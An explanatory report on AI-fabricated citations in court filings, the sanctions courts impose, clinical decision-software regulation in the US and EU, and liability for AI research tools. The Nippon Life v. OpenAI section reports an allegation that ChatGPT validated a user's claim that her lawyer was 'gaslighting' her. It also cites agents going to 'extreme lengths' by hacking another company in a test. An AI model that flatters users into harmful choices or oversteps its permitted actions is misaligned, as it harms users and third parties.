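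The use of the court's inherent power instead of Rule 11 also helped the firm, Butler Snow. Rule 11 normally makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations, as it did in *Mata*. Under the inherent power, Judge Manasco looked at the firm's own conduct and found it reasonable. Butler Snow had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research. After the errors came to light, it paid another firm to investigate these lawyers' filings in Alabama's federal courts and the Eleventh Circuit back to April 2023.

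Lawyers who work with an outside firm can also be responsible for its errors. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer was from another state and worked with a local lawyer. Keckley (2026) reports in *Out-Of-State Counsel's Fake Citations Cost Oregon Atty $14K* that the judge sanctioned the local lawyer for failing to catch the fake cases and failing to participate meaningfully. The local lawyer said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs, according to the ABA Journal.

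Courts usually don't punish clients who played no part in the error. In *Couvrette*, however, the court suspected that one plaintiff had used AI to help write the briefs. It permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, and that plaintiff told a reporter she planned to appeal.

A party that misses fabrications in its opponent's brief can also lose money. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), an employment case in the California Court of Appeal, 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated, although most of the cited cases were real. The judges found the fabrications themselves, fined the lawyer $10,000 and notified the State Bar. They refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's fees, partly because that side had not alerted the court. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (June 2026), both sides were at fault for false citations.

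### How courts choose the penalty

Courts often treat the lawyer's response to being challenged as at least as important as the original error.

| Case | Response | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (D. Or. 2025) | Promptly admitted two fake citations and took voluntary corrective steps | None |
| *Johnson v. Dunn* (N.D. Ala. 2025) | Admitted the errors and apologised | Reprimand, removal from the case, bar referral |
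| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (Cal. App. 2025) | Expressed remorse but called the errors "isolated" | $10,000 |
| *Fletcher v. Experian* (5th Cir. 2026) | Was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (S.D.N.Y. 2023) | Stood by the cases for weeks | $5,000 |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (D. Or. 2025) | Did not explain them | $15,500, legal fees and dismissal of the claims |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (6th Cir. 2026) | Refused to answer the court's questions | $15,000 for each lawyer, legal fees and double costs |

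The Oregon cases fit this pattern best. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes both and notes the "total lack of remorse" that the judge saw in *Couvrette*. The lawyers in that case cited 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations in three briefs over five months. According to Vaquill, they then deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law, which the court called a cover-up.

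The judge in *Couvrette* based the fine on a formula from *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio*, a state appeal in which two invented cases and one invented quotation cost $2,000. Both fines fit a price of $500 per case and $1,000 per quotation:

(2 × $500) + (1 × $1,000) = $2,000

(15 × $500) + (8 × $1,000) = $15,500

A formula like this makes fines predictable, but it doesn't account for how much work each error caused. The opponents' legal fees can matter far more than the fine. The amount recorded for *Couvrette* had reached $110,204 by March 2026.

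Although the Alabama lawyers were candid and Judge Manasco acknowledged their remorse, she removed them from the case because she thought the usual reprimands and modest fines were not working. Another judge might have fined them $1,000, so the outcome also depends on who hears the case.

In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (Bush, 2026), the court found more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in three appeals over a city fireworks show. It ordered the two lawyers to say who had written the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations. They replied that the order was void because a clerk had signed it. Both had previously been disciplined for dishonesty towards courts, and one received a five-year suspension from a federal trial court while the appeals were under way. The $15,000 fines are therefore a poor guide to what a lawyer with a clean record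 would face.

LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court never established that AI had produced the fakes. It did not have to, because lawyers must read a case before citing it, however they found it. The lawyers also could not excuse the fakes by pointing to the genuine authority in their briefs. In *Johnson*, Butler Snow argued that its legal points were right and that real cases supported them. Judge Manasco called this luck and refused to reduce the penalty, since a lighter penalty would encourage lawyers who already felt sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

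#### When the case itself ends

A few courts have ended a case partly or wholly as a sanction. In *Witkins v. McGreevy*, the Oregon Supreme Court asked the people who had filed a petition to explain the false citations in it. Less than 12 hours later, they filed a response that cited at least four more nonexistent cases. The State of Oregon reports that they blamed a service called LegalAI and had relied partly on Google Scholar in their review. The court struck the petition and the response and dismissed the proceeding.

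Most cases survive the discovery of fabricated citations. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who tracks these rulings, told AFP that some lawyers still win "because they were right on the merits". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered three hours of training, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. This seems fair to the client, who may have had a good claim and a careless lawyer. Dismissal is easier to justify when the client helped write the false material or the same people repeat the error after a warning.

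#### England

English judges have similar powers. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two cases together in *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey*. In one, a barrister had cited five nonexistent cases in a homeless man's housing claim. In the other, a solicitor had relied on a client's AI research, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

The judges found grounds to begin contempt proceedings against the barrister but referred her to her professional regulator instead. They warned that the worst cases could lead to a police investigation for perverting the course of justice. They also called on the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps to prevent such errors, so English lawyers who manage others share responsibility for preventing them.

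### Errors in judges' own orders

Judges have made similar mistakes. Two American federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew faulty orders in July 2025. They later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of their staff had used AI in drafting the orders.

Charlotin also lists an Indian case from January 2026 with four invented authorities, and names a judge as their source. He labels AI use as only alleged in a Scottish employment tribunal case, *Peggie v. Fife Health Board*. The tribunal corrected false quotations in its judgment but denied that AI had caused them, and attributed them to correspondence between the judge and a colleague.

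A false citation in a court order can do more harm than one in a brief. The order has legal force until someone corrects it, and another court may rely on it. Rule 11 applies to lawyers and parties, not judges, so the remedy is usually a correction or an appeal.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's database is the main public record of these cases. It had 206 entries in July 2025, according to NPR (2025). Vaquill found 2,184 on 12 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Vaquill attributed 885 (59%) of the American entries to people representing themselves, 587 (39%) to lawyers, and the rest to others, such as expert witnesses, prosecutors and judges.

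Charlotin includes a decision if a court discusses AI use in more than a passing reference and finds, or implies, that someone relied on invented material. The invented material is usually false citations, but it can also be other AI-generated arguments. He includes some cases in which AI use was never confirmed. Many entries record only a warning or an order to explain, rather than a sanction. Of the 587 American entries for lawyers, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 recorded a payment above $1. The median payment was $3,000, but some payments include the opponent's legal fees as well as fines.

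The American entries for lawyers rose from four in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. These figures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. The number of entries depends on several things:

entries = AI-assisted filings × share with false material × share that someone notices × share that a court discusses and Charlotin finds

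The number of entries is known, but the number of filings lawyers prepare with AI and the error rate in those filings are not. At the pace of 2026 so far, the year would end with about 465 entries for lawyers, 2.25 times the 2025 figure. If lawyers also prepared 2.25 times as many filings with AI and nothing else changed, the error rate would be the same as in 2025. If they prepared three times as many, the rate would have fallen. Judges and opponents have probably also become better at spotting fabricated citations, which would raise the count even if lawyers were making fewer errors.

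The split between lawyers and other people has the same weakness. Self-represented people have more entries, but this does not show that they make more errors per filing. The database is more useful for learning which errors courts notice and how they respond.

### Professional duties and filing rules

American lawyers had duties of competence and honesty long before chatbots existed. In 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of lawyers, applied these duties to AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules, but many of those rules follow the ABA's model.

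Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use. Managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and supervising lawyers must make sure that the people they oversee follow them. The amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. For anything filed in court, however, lawyers must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors, including the omission of controlling authority.

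The court in *Noland* was stricter, holding that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not "personally read and verified". This is the safer rule for legal research tools, which tend to cite real sources for claims those sources do not support.

*Johnson* shows why a written policy is not enough. Reeves knew about Butler Snow's policy and broke it, and the firm's usual workflow let the motions reach the court without anyone checking the new citations. The firm later promised to check before every filing that each authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. In April 2026, another prominent firm, New York's Sullivan & Cromwell, had to apologise for AI errors.

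#### Disclosure and certification

Courts have tried two kinds of filing rule. A disclosure rule requires lawyers to state whether they used AI. A certification rule requires them to confirm that they checked their citations.

In 2026, Florida adopted a rule requiring certification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", as quoted in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Certification is more useful than disclosing AI use because it also covers human errors, and because a lawyer may not know that an ordinary research product contains AI. The quoted wording does not clearly require that the authorities support the argument, although a lawyer's other duties do.

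The Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for AI and decided against it. A certificate largely repeats what a signature already means under Rule 11, and LoDuca signed under penalty of perjury without reading a single case. A certificate mainly helps by reminding honest lawyers to check and making it harder for others to claim they did not know they had to.

Some judges require certification only after an error, so the extra work falls on those who have shown they need it. In *Lnu v. Blanche* in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a firm, along with a $2,500 fine for each of the lawyers and a six-month suspension from practising before the court. A judge in Georgia ordered a lawyer to take six hours of training and to file a sworn statement with every later document that the lawyer had personally checked its citations.

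### Whether sanctions deter

Manasco and the judges in *Whiting* argued that small fines had failed, because new cases kept appearing. The rising count is weak evidence for this, since lawyers' use of AI was growing at the same time and there might have been even more false citations without the fines. For the same reason, the continued growth in 2026 does not prove that the harsher penalty in *Johnson* failed.

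A rough calculation shows why the chance of being caught matters as much as the fine. Take the earlier example of a brief with 20 citations, and suppose the lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour. Looking up the citations then costs $100, and reading the cases costs $1,500. If the only penalty were the median payment of $3,000, it would make financial sense to do the check when the chance of a penalty for skipping it exceeded:

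- $100 ÷ $3,000, or about 3%, for the quick lookup
- $1,500 ÷ $3,000, or 50%, for reading every case

The chance that a court will catch a fabricated citation is unknown, but it is surely far below 50% for a typical brief. A $3,000 fine might therefore persuade lawyers to confirm that cases exist but not to read them. Embarrassment, lost clients and the threat to a licence add to the penalty, and most lawyers have better reasons than money to read what they cite. Still, checking more filings would probably deter more fabricated citations than doubling the fine. Software could check the filings first, but court staff would have to review its false alarms.

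Deterrence also depends on lawyers knowing about the risk and weighing it. The lawyer in *Noland* claimed not to know that AI could invent authority, and training may work better than larger fines for such lawyers. Reeves knew the danger and took the risk anyway, which makes *Johnson* a stronger argument for heavier penalties. Fines also deter less if nobody collects them. Wilson agreed to pay the federal court $250 a month but had paid nothing by the disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

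Heavier penalties could discourage lawyers from admitting errors. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Fletcher* that it would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if the lawyer had been more forthcoming, and the Ninth Circuit made a similar point in *Lnu*. A clear policy of reducing penalties for early correction protects opponents and courts from weeks of wasted work. A better test of all these measures would compare random samples of filings from before and after a court changed its penalties or rules, using similar courts that changed nothing as a control.

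### People without lawyers

Rule 11 also applies to people who represent themselves, but the standard for a reasonable inquiry may be less demanding for them than for a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription. Courts are usually lenient with them. Of the 30 entries for self-represented people that Charlotin dated from 13 to 26 January 2026, 15 recorded a warning, seven listed no penalty, and only two recorded an order to pay. Three of the 18 entries for lawyers recorded a warning. The sample covers only two weeks, and the entries come from several countries.

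In one of the Florida cases, the judge recommended no sanction because the plaintiff had no lawyer, had tried to correct the errors and had dropped the case. In December 2025, however, the Tenth Circuit upheld a ruling against a self-represented woman and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissing the appeal. The same month, a California appeals court imposed a fine and costs totalling $64,235 on another self-represented litigant.

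Leniency is reasonable when people without lawyers make a first mistake. They often cannot afford the databases needed for a full check, and many lack the professional training to know that one is necessary. But investigating a false citation costs the other side just as much no matter who filed it, and the other side may not have much money either.

Ordering someone to supply the sources they cite can be fairer than fining them. In January 2026, a federal court in Montana ordered a self-represented man to file paper copies of every authority he cited. Such an order makes the person citing a case find it first and saves the opponent from searching for it. Free databases lack some real decisions, so the court should accept an explanation of where the person looked and help them obtain paywalled decisions.

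## Regulation of the tools and liability for harm

A company may need a medical-device regulator's permission before it can market a clinical research tool. Legal research software faces no comparable review in the United States. In both fields, people harmed by a bad answer may be able to sue, but they would have to prove more than that the answer was wrong.

### The American test for clinical software

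The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, which can include software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the Act's four criteria for this exclusion. The guidance does not bind the agency or the public.

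| Criterion | What it requires | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The software does not analyse medical images or signals | Interpreting an uploaded heart tracing |
| Information | It uses medical information, such as patient records, guidelines and published studies | Relying on data that medicine has not accepted as relevant |
| Recommendation | It supports a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it | Giving the recommendation to patients |
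| Independent review | The professional can review the basis of the recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software | Guiding an emergency decision |

A function is a device unless it meets all four criteria, but the FDA sometimes chooses not to enforce its rules against low-risk devices.

A single product can contain both kinds of function. Martyniuk and McNeil found that OpenEvidence offers registered users literature searches, diagnostic support, more than 50 clinical calculators and a way to add attachments. The FDA lists matching a patient's details to peer-reviewed papers as an example of a function that can stay outside device regulation, but analysing an attached scan would not qualify.

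Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* notes that the FDA has relaxed its approach to software that gives a single recommendation. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is software that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The main hurdle for a literature-search tool is therefore independent review.

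The FDA recommends that the maker describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also point out missing patient information. Its sources should be identifiable and available to the user, with a date or version for guidelines.

One example in the guidance is software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It shows the doctor how the developer selected the studies and which ones best match the patient. It also identifies the full reports and summarises each study's size, outcomes and design. An answer with a row of numbered links gives a doctor much less information.

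### Whether a link is enough

Suppose a tool recommends a treatment and links to a real study that does not support it. The vendor could argue that the tool still meets the fourth criterion, because a doctor who opens the link can find the error. A critic could respond that the study is not the basis of the recommendation. For example, a doctor who read the study that GPT-4o cited for its ibuprofen advice could reject the advice but could not learn what the advice was based on.

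The counterargument fits the guidance better. The FDA wants the professional to understand how the software's logic applies to the patient, and a working link to an irrelevant study does not explain that. But the statute is about what the maker intends the software to enable, so one misgrounded citation probably would not turn a tool into a device. A vendor that knew its links often failed to support its answers would find it harder to claim it designed the tool for independent review.

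The FDA also assumes that a professional making an urgent decision will not have time to review the basis for a tool's recommendation, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not defined when a decision is time-critical. The OpenEvidence answers in the large reference audit had about 33 citations each. At two minutes per citation, checking them all would take about 66 minutes, which few doctors have even for a routine decision. A tool that showed the deciding passage next to each important claim would have a stronger case for meeting the criterion.

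*FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, is more cautious about language models in general and advises companies to expect device oversight if a model is opaque, time-critical or directive. A list of references does not make a model transparent, because it does not show how the model chose or weighed the sources.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

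On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper does not change the January policy. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA would judge risk by how independently a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency is also considering whether generalists need more protection than specialists, and how to handle a conversation that starts with general information and gradually turns into instructions.

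The FDA suggests testing the competence of products that are medical devices somewhat as medicine tests trainees, on knowledge, safety and communication. A hospital could then run the software alongside normal care without letting it affect patients. Makers might have to repeat the tests after release, since a supplier's update to the underlying language model can change the answers. These tests would be a good opportunity to check whether citations support their claims and how often a tool answers when it should abstain.

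The paper drew hundreds of comments, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). Groups representing doctors and hospitals want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate their products, according to Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two measures of risk but wants the framework to exclude software that is not legally a device. If the FDA agrees, a literature-search tool that meets the four criteria would avoid the new tests.

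### European rules and application dates

In the European Union, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. EU guidance excludes software that only stores, transmits or searches for information, and software that does not act for the benefit of individual patients. A tool that lists papers on heart failure is therefore probably not a device, but one that recommends a drug for a particular patient probably is. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions normally belongs in class IIa or higher, which means an independent body must assess it before sale.

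The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI medical device as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessment. It separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including some in the courts.

| Tool and intended use | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Lists medical papers on a topic | Not high-risk |
| Recommends treatment for a particular patient | High-risk, if device law requires outside assessment |
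| Helps a law firm research a case | Not high-risk for that use alone |
| Helps a judge research the law and apply it to facts | High-risk |

Tandem Health's *European clinical decision support alternatives to OpenEvidence* overstates the Act's scope by saying it classifies AI-based clinical decision support as high-risk, without mentioning this condition. Tandem Health sells to European clinicians, so it benefits if they believe American tools cannot meet the rules.

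Makers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them, and must take account of automation bias. They must also state accuracy levels in the instructions for use, which would give buyers some of the figures that vendors now leave out. A vendor could still choose an accuracy measure that ignores misgrounded citations.

These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, respectively. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual & Digital Health Digest* (2026) reported in June that negotiators had provisionally agreed to defer key obligations. A provisional agreement does not change the law, so a vendor should plan around the later dates only if the amending regulation is in force. The medical-device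 rules may also change. In January the Commission called for evidence on its proposed amendments to them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual and Digital Health Digest* (2026).

### OpenEvidence leaves Europe

OpenEvidence withdrew from the EU and the UK in April 2026. Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* cites a report from 28 April and describes the notice shown to users, which attributed the withdrawal to "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems". Vera Health, a competitor, dates the withdrawal to 28 April.

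The notice did not identify a particular rule. Telehealth and Telecare Aware blames the AI Act, but the Act's high-risk duties had not started in April and the Act does not apply in the UK. Medical-device law already applied in both the EU and the UK. The company may have been preparing for future duties or worried that regulators would treat its product as a medical device.

The withdrawal protects European patients from OpenEvidence's errors only if their doctors switch to something at least as reliable. A doctor who switches to a general chatbot may get worse references than before.

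### Legal research software

No American agency approves legal research software the way the FDA approves medical devices. Consumer-protection law covers vendors' claims about their products, and lawyers have professional duties regarding what they file. Rules against practising law without a licence do not apply well to a database sold to lawyers, because a licensed lawyer still advises the client.

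The AI Act leaves a similar gap, since it lists research tools as high-risk when judges use them but not when lawyers do. An invented case can therefore reach a judge through a lawyer's brief without the tool counting as high-risk. One reason for the difference is that the other side can challenge a lawyer's brief before the judge decides, while an error in the judge's own research may go straight into the ruling. That protection is weaker if the other side has no lawyer. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but disclosure does not make the citations more accurate.

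### When a lawyer loses a motion

Someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused harm, and that the harm resulted in a loss the law compensates.

In a hypothetical case, a client falls ill, does not respond to a lawsuit and faces a $200,000 judgment. A new lawyer asks the court to set the judgment aside, relying on a real decision that, according to a research tool, excuses such delays. The tool has attributed the trial court's ruling to the appeals court, which reversed it. The judge reads the decision and denies the motion.

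The lawyer clearly owed the client a duty. The client can also prove breach fairly easily, because the error would have been obvious to anyone who read the case. The lawyer could argue that careful lawyers use the same tool, but the vendor's warning to vet every citation would help the client show that careful lawyers also check the tool's citations.

Causation is much harder to prove. If the law offered no excuse for the delay, the motion would have failed whatever the lawyer cited, and the client lost little more than the fee. Tools often produce misgrounded citations because no good authority exists, so many clients with a justified complaint will fail to prove causation.

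If good authority did exist, the client must usually show that a competent lawyer would probably have won the motion and then defeated or reduced the original claim. Suppose the chance of avoiding the whole judgment was 60%. An American court applying the usual standard could award the full $200,000. English courts can instead award the value of the lost chance, which would be $120,000. If the chance was 30%, the American client would get nothing and the English client would get $60,000.

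A law firm normally has to pay for negligence by its lawyers in the course of their work, even if the firm itself did nothing wrong. A good AI policy is therefore less useful against such a claim than it was to Butler Snow, which avoided court sanctions partly because of its policy. The client can also claim that the firm itself was negligent, for example by setting deadlines that left no time to read cases.

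A client's claim against the vendor is difficult because the client never bought the tool, and American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial losses between people who have no contract. An exception covers careless information supplied to guide business decisions, but it usually protects only a limited group of intended recipients. The vendor would argue that only its customers belong to this group. The client could reply that lawyers do research on behalf of clients, so the vendor knew that clients would suffer from an error.

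The lawyer does have a contract with the vendor, but it may limit what the vendor has to pay. If the limit were one year's subscription fee of $6,000, the lawyer could recover at most 3% of a $200,000 loss.

### When a doctor changes a treatment

In the medical case, a patient takes a blood thinner after a clot with no obvious cause. The doctor asks a research tool how long treatment should last. The tool cites a real trial and states that stopping after three months is safe, but the trial included only patients whose clots followed surgery. The doctor stops the drug, and the patient has another clot within a year.

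The doctor owed the patient a duty of care, so the dispute would be about breach. Telehealth and Telecare Aware reports OpenEvidence's claim that 40% of American doctors use it daily, and a court would be unlikely to find a doctor careless merely for using such a tool. Breach would depend on whether a reasonable doctor would have checked which patients were in the trial before stopping an important drug. If the abstract mentioned the surgical patients, the doctor's position is weak. It is stronger if that detail appeared only in the full article behind a paywall, although the doctor could still have consulted a guideline.

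In an experiment published in 2021, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge such decisions as mock jurors. Participants judged doctors more favourably when they accepted an AI recommendation for standard care than when they rejected it. Following the tool could therefore help a doctor who gave standard care, but this doctor used it to depart from standard care.

To prove causation, the patient must show that continuing the drug would probably have prevented the clot. Suppose the yearly risk is 10% without the drug and 2% with it. The probability that stopping caused the clot is then roughly

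(risk after stopping − risk with treatment) ÷ risk after stopping = (10% − 2%) ÷ 10% = 80%

That is above the usual 50% threshold. If the drug reduced the risk only from 10% to 6%, the result would be 40% and the claim could fail, even though stopping was a mistake. The patient must also show that the doctor would have continued the drug after checking. The losses could include medical costs, lost earnings and pain.

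A hospital is normally liable for negligence by doctors it employs. Many American hospital doctors are independent contractors, so the patient may have to show that the hospital itself was negligent, for example by ignoring complaints about the AI tool. A hospital that builds a tool into its patient-record system, as OpenEvidence's deal with Mount Sinai provides for, bears more responsibility than one whose doctors use the tool on their own phones.

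The vendor faces a greater risk of liability than in the legal case because the patient suffered a physical injury. American product liability law allows claims for such injuries even if the patient has no contract with the vendor. Under the usual test for a design defect, the patient would have to show that a reasonable change to the design would have prevented the harm. For example, the vendor could have designed the tool to compare the patients in the trial with the patient described in the question, or to withhold the recommendation.

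The patient also needs to know what the tool wrote. Martyniuk and McNeil found that the same question can produce different answers on different days or accounts, so repeating the search after the injury may not reproduce the error. The case could depend on a saved copy in the patient's record or on the vendor's logs.

### The vendor's defences

Vendors can point first to their disclaimers. A warning may defeat a claim by a customer who accepted it, and courts are generally more willing to enforce limits on liability between businesses than against consumers. But the patient and the lawyer's client never accepted any terms. A disclaimer is also less convincing if the vendor promotes the tool as a way to save hours of research but tells users in the small print to repeat that research.

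The second defence is that a professional should have caught the error. Drug and device makers have a similar defence in the United States, where an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy their duty to warn the patient. But a doctor given only a generic warning that AI can make mistakes cannot tell which answers are risky. Vendors also know that busy users skip checks, so a missed error is a foreseeable result of the design. A court could divide the blame between the vendor and the professional. If the vendor bore 30% of a $500,000 loss, its share would be $150,000, though in some states the patient could collect the full amount from either defendant.

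The third defence is that the tool supplies information and is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom pickers needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia, and the Ninth Circuit refused to treat the book's contents as a product. It compared aviation charts, which other courts had treated as products, to a compass. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of a chatbot app rather than the ideas in its output.

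A research tool resembles both the encyclopedia and the chart in some ways. A patient who argues only that a sentence about blood thinners was false makes the claim that failed in *Winter*. The patient would do better to argue that the software attached a citation without checking whether the source supported the sentence, which is a design fault.

Vendors also give up a possible defence when their tools stay outside device regulation. Federal law blocks many state-law injury claims over devices that have passed the FDA's strictest form of approval, but this protection doesn't cover tools the FDA never reviewed.

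### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including software supplied online. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the maker was careless.

The directive could help the patient because a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the patient. It also cannot pay the patient less because the doctor made a mistake too, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor.

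The directive does not help the lawyer's client, because it covers death, injury, and certain damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. The client would still have to rely on national law. The Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal that would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI.

Even the patient faces a dispute over whether the software supplied a product or only information. The directive's preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books, is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old directive in *VI v. Krone* (2021), ruling that bad advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader had a toxic reaction.

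A vendor will probably argue that a false medical summary is like the horseradish column. The comparison is imperfect because the newspaper printed the same text for every reader, while the tool searches for sources and generates an answer to each question. Courts will have to decide whether that process is part of the software or its output is only information. Until they do, it is too early to assume that the directive makes vendors liable for every harmful answer.

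The old directive still covers products placed on the market before the new one applies, but a substantial modification can make an older product count as new. When software changes every few weeks, the parties may disagree about which version gave the advice and which directive covers it.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The best-known lawsuit over AI legal output involves a general chatbot, and the plaintiff is the user's opponent. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer advised that the settlement barred her from reopening the case. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, recounts the insurer's allegation that Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had been "gaslighting" her. ChatGPT agreed, and Dela Torre fired the lawyers.

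According to the National Law Review, ChatGPT allegedly drafted the motion to reopen the case, which the court denied on 13 February 2025. Dela Torre had filed a new lawsuit the day before. Nippon attributes more than 60 filings to ChatGPT, including one with a fabricated citation.

Nippon sued OpenAI in Chicago in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists three claims: interfering with the settlement contract, abuse of the legal process and practising law without a licence. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. According to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026), OpenAI called ChatGPT a research aid and argued that Dela Torre was entitled to use it and responsible for her own arguments. OpenAI added that users agree not to treat the output as a substitute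 for professional advice. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

The dispute is largely about knowledge and intent. OpenAI argues that software which predicts words cannot knowingly encourage someone to break a contract. Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the model and allegedly knew about the conversations because it monitored chats. Nippon also cites OpenAI's description of AI agents that went to "extreme lengths" to reach a goal when they hacked another company. This is weak evidence about Dela Torre's conversations, because behaviour in a hacking test does not show that OpenAI intended to disrupt a particular settlement.

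The disclaimer is also in dispute. According to PYMNTS, Nippon claims that OpenAI did not ban reliance on ChatGPT for legal advice until October 2025, after most of the events. Even an earlier ban would not have bound Nippon, because it was not the user.

Kalish finds Nippon's choice of statute for the licensing claim odd. Illinois has a 1917 law that bars corporations from providing legal services, but Nippon relied on an older one written for unlicensed individuals. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT is not a person, and that people may represent themselves. In Kalish's view, an unlicensed friend who gave Dela Torre the same help would have no such exemption.

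The outcome of Nippon's suit will matter for chatbots that advise people without lawyers. It will be less relevant to research tools, because Nippon is suing mainly over a campaign of litigation, not one bad citation. A claim against a research-tool vendor by an injured patient or a lawyer's client would depend on the questions of product, causation and loss described above. Published rulings may be a poor guide to how often such claims arise, since vendors and professional customers can settle privately or go to arbitration.

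### Malpractice insurance and AI exclusions

A client or patient who wins a claim may depend on the professional's insurer to pay it. An ordinary malpractice policy covers negligent professional services, and one that does not mention AI will often cover an error made with an AI tool. Some insurers have started to write exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. General liability policies cover ordinary business accidents and usually leave professional errors to separate insurance.

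An exclusion drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley is more worrying for professionals, because it was written for policies that include professional liability and applies to almost any use of AI. The lawyer who lost the motion was negligent mainly in not reading a case, but under such wording the insurer could still refuse to pay because the error began with an AI tool. The lawyer would then owe the $200,000 personally, and the client might never collect it.

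Lawyers' malpractice insurance policies commonly exclude fines and court sanctions, so one false citation can lead to both a malpractice claim that the policy covers and a penalty that it doesn't. Before adopting a tool, a firm or clinic should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers errors that begin with AI output, and whether coverage requires a record of human review.

### Who answers for a clinical decision

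The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. It expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be able to explain why, even if the patient does well. Saying that the tool cited a trial would be a poor explanation if the doctor had not checked whether the trial included similar patients.

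In June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies calling for AI to assist doctors under their oversight, not make decisions on its own. Under its older policies, which give developers more responsibility, liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm, and developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for system failures.

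These positions are less contradictory than they look. A medical board can discipline a doctor but has no power over a software company, so it concentrates on the doctor's duty. A court can hold both the doctor and the company responsible. The doctor in the blood-thinner case could have checked who was in the trial, but only the vendor could have measured how often its tool made that kind of mistake.

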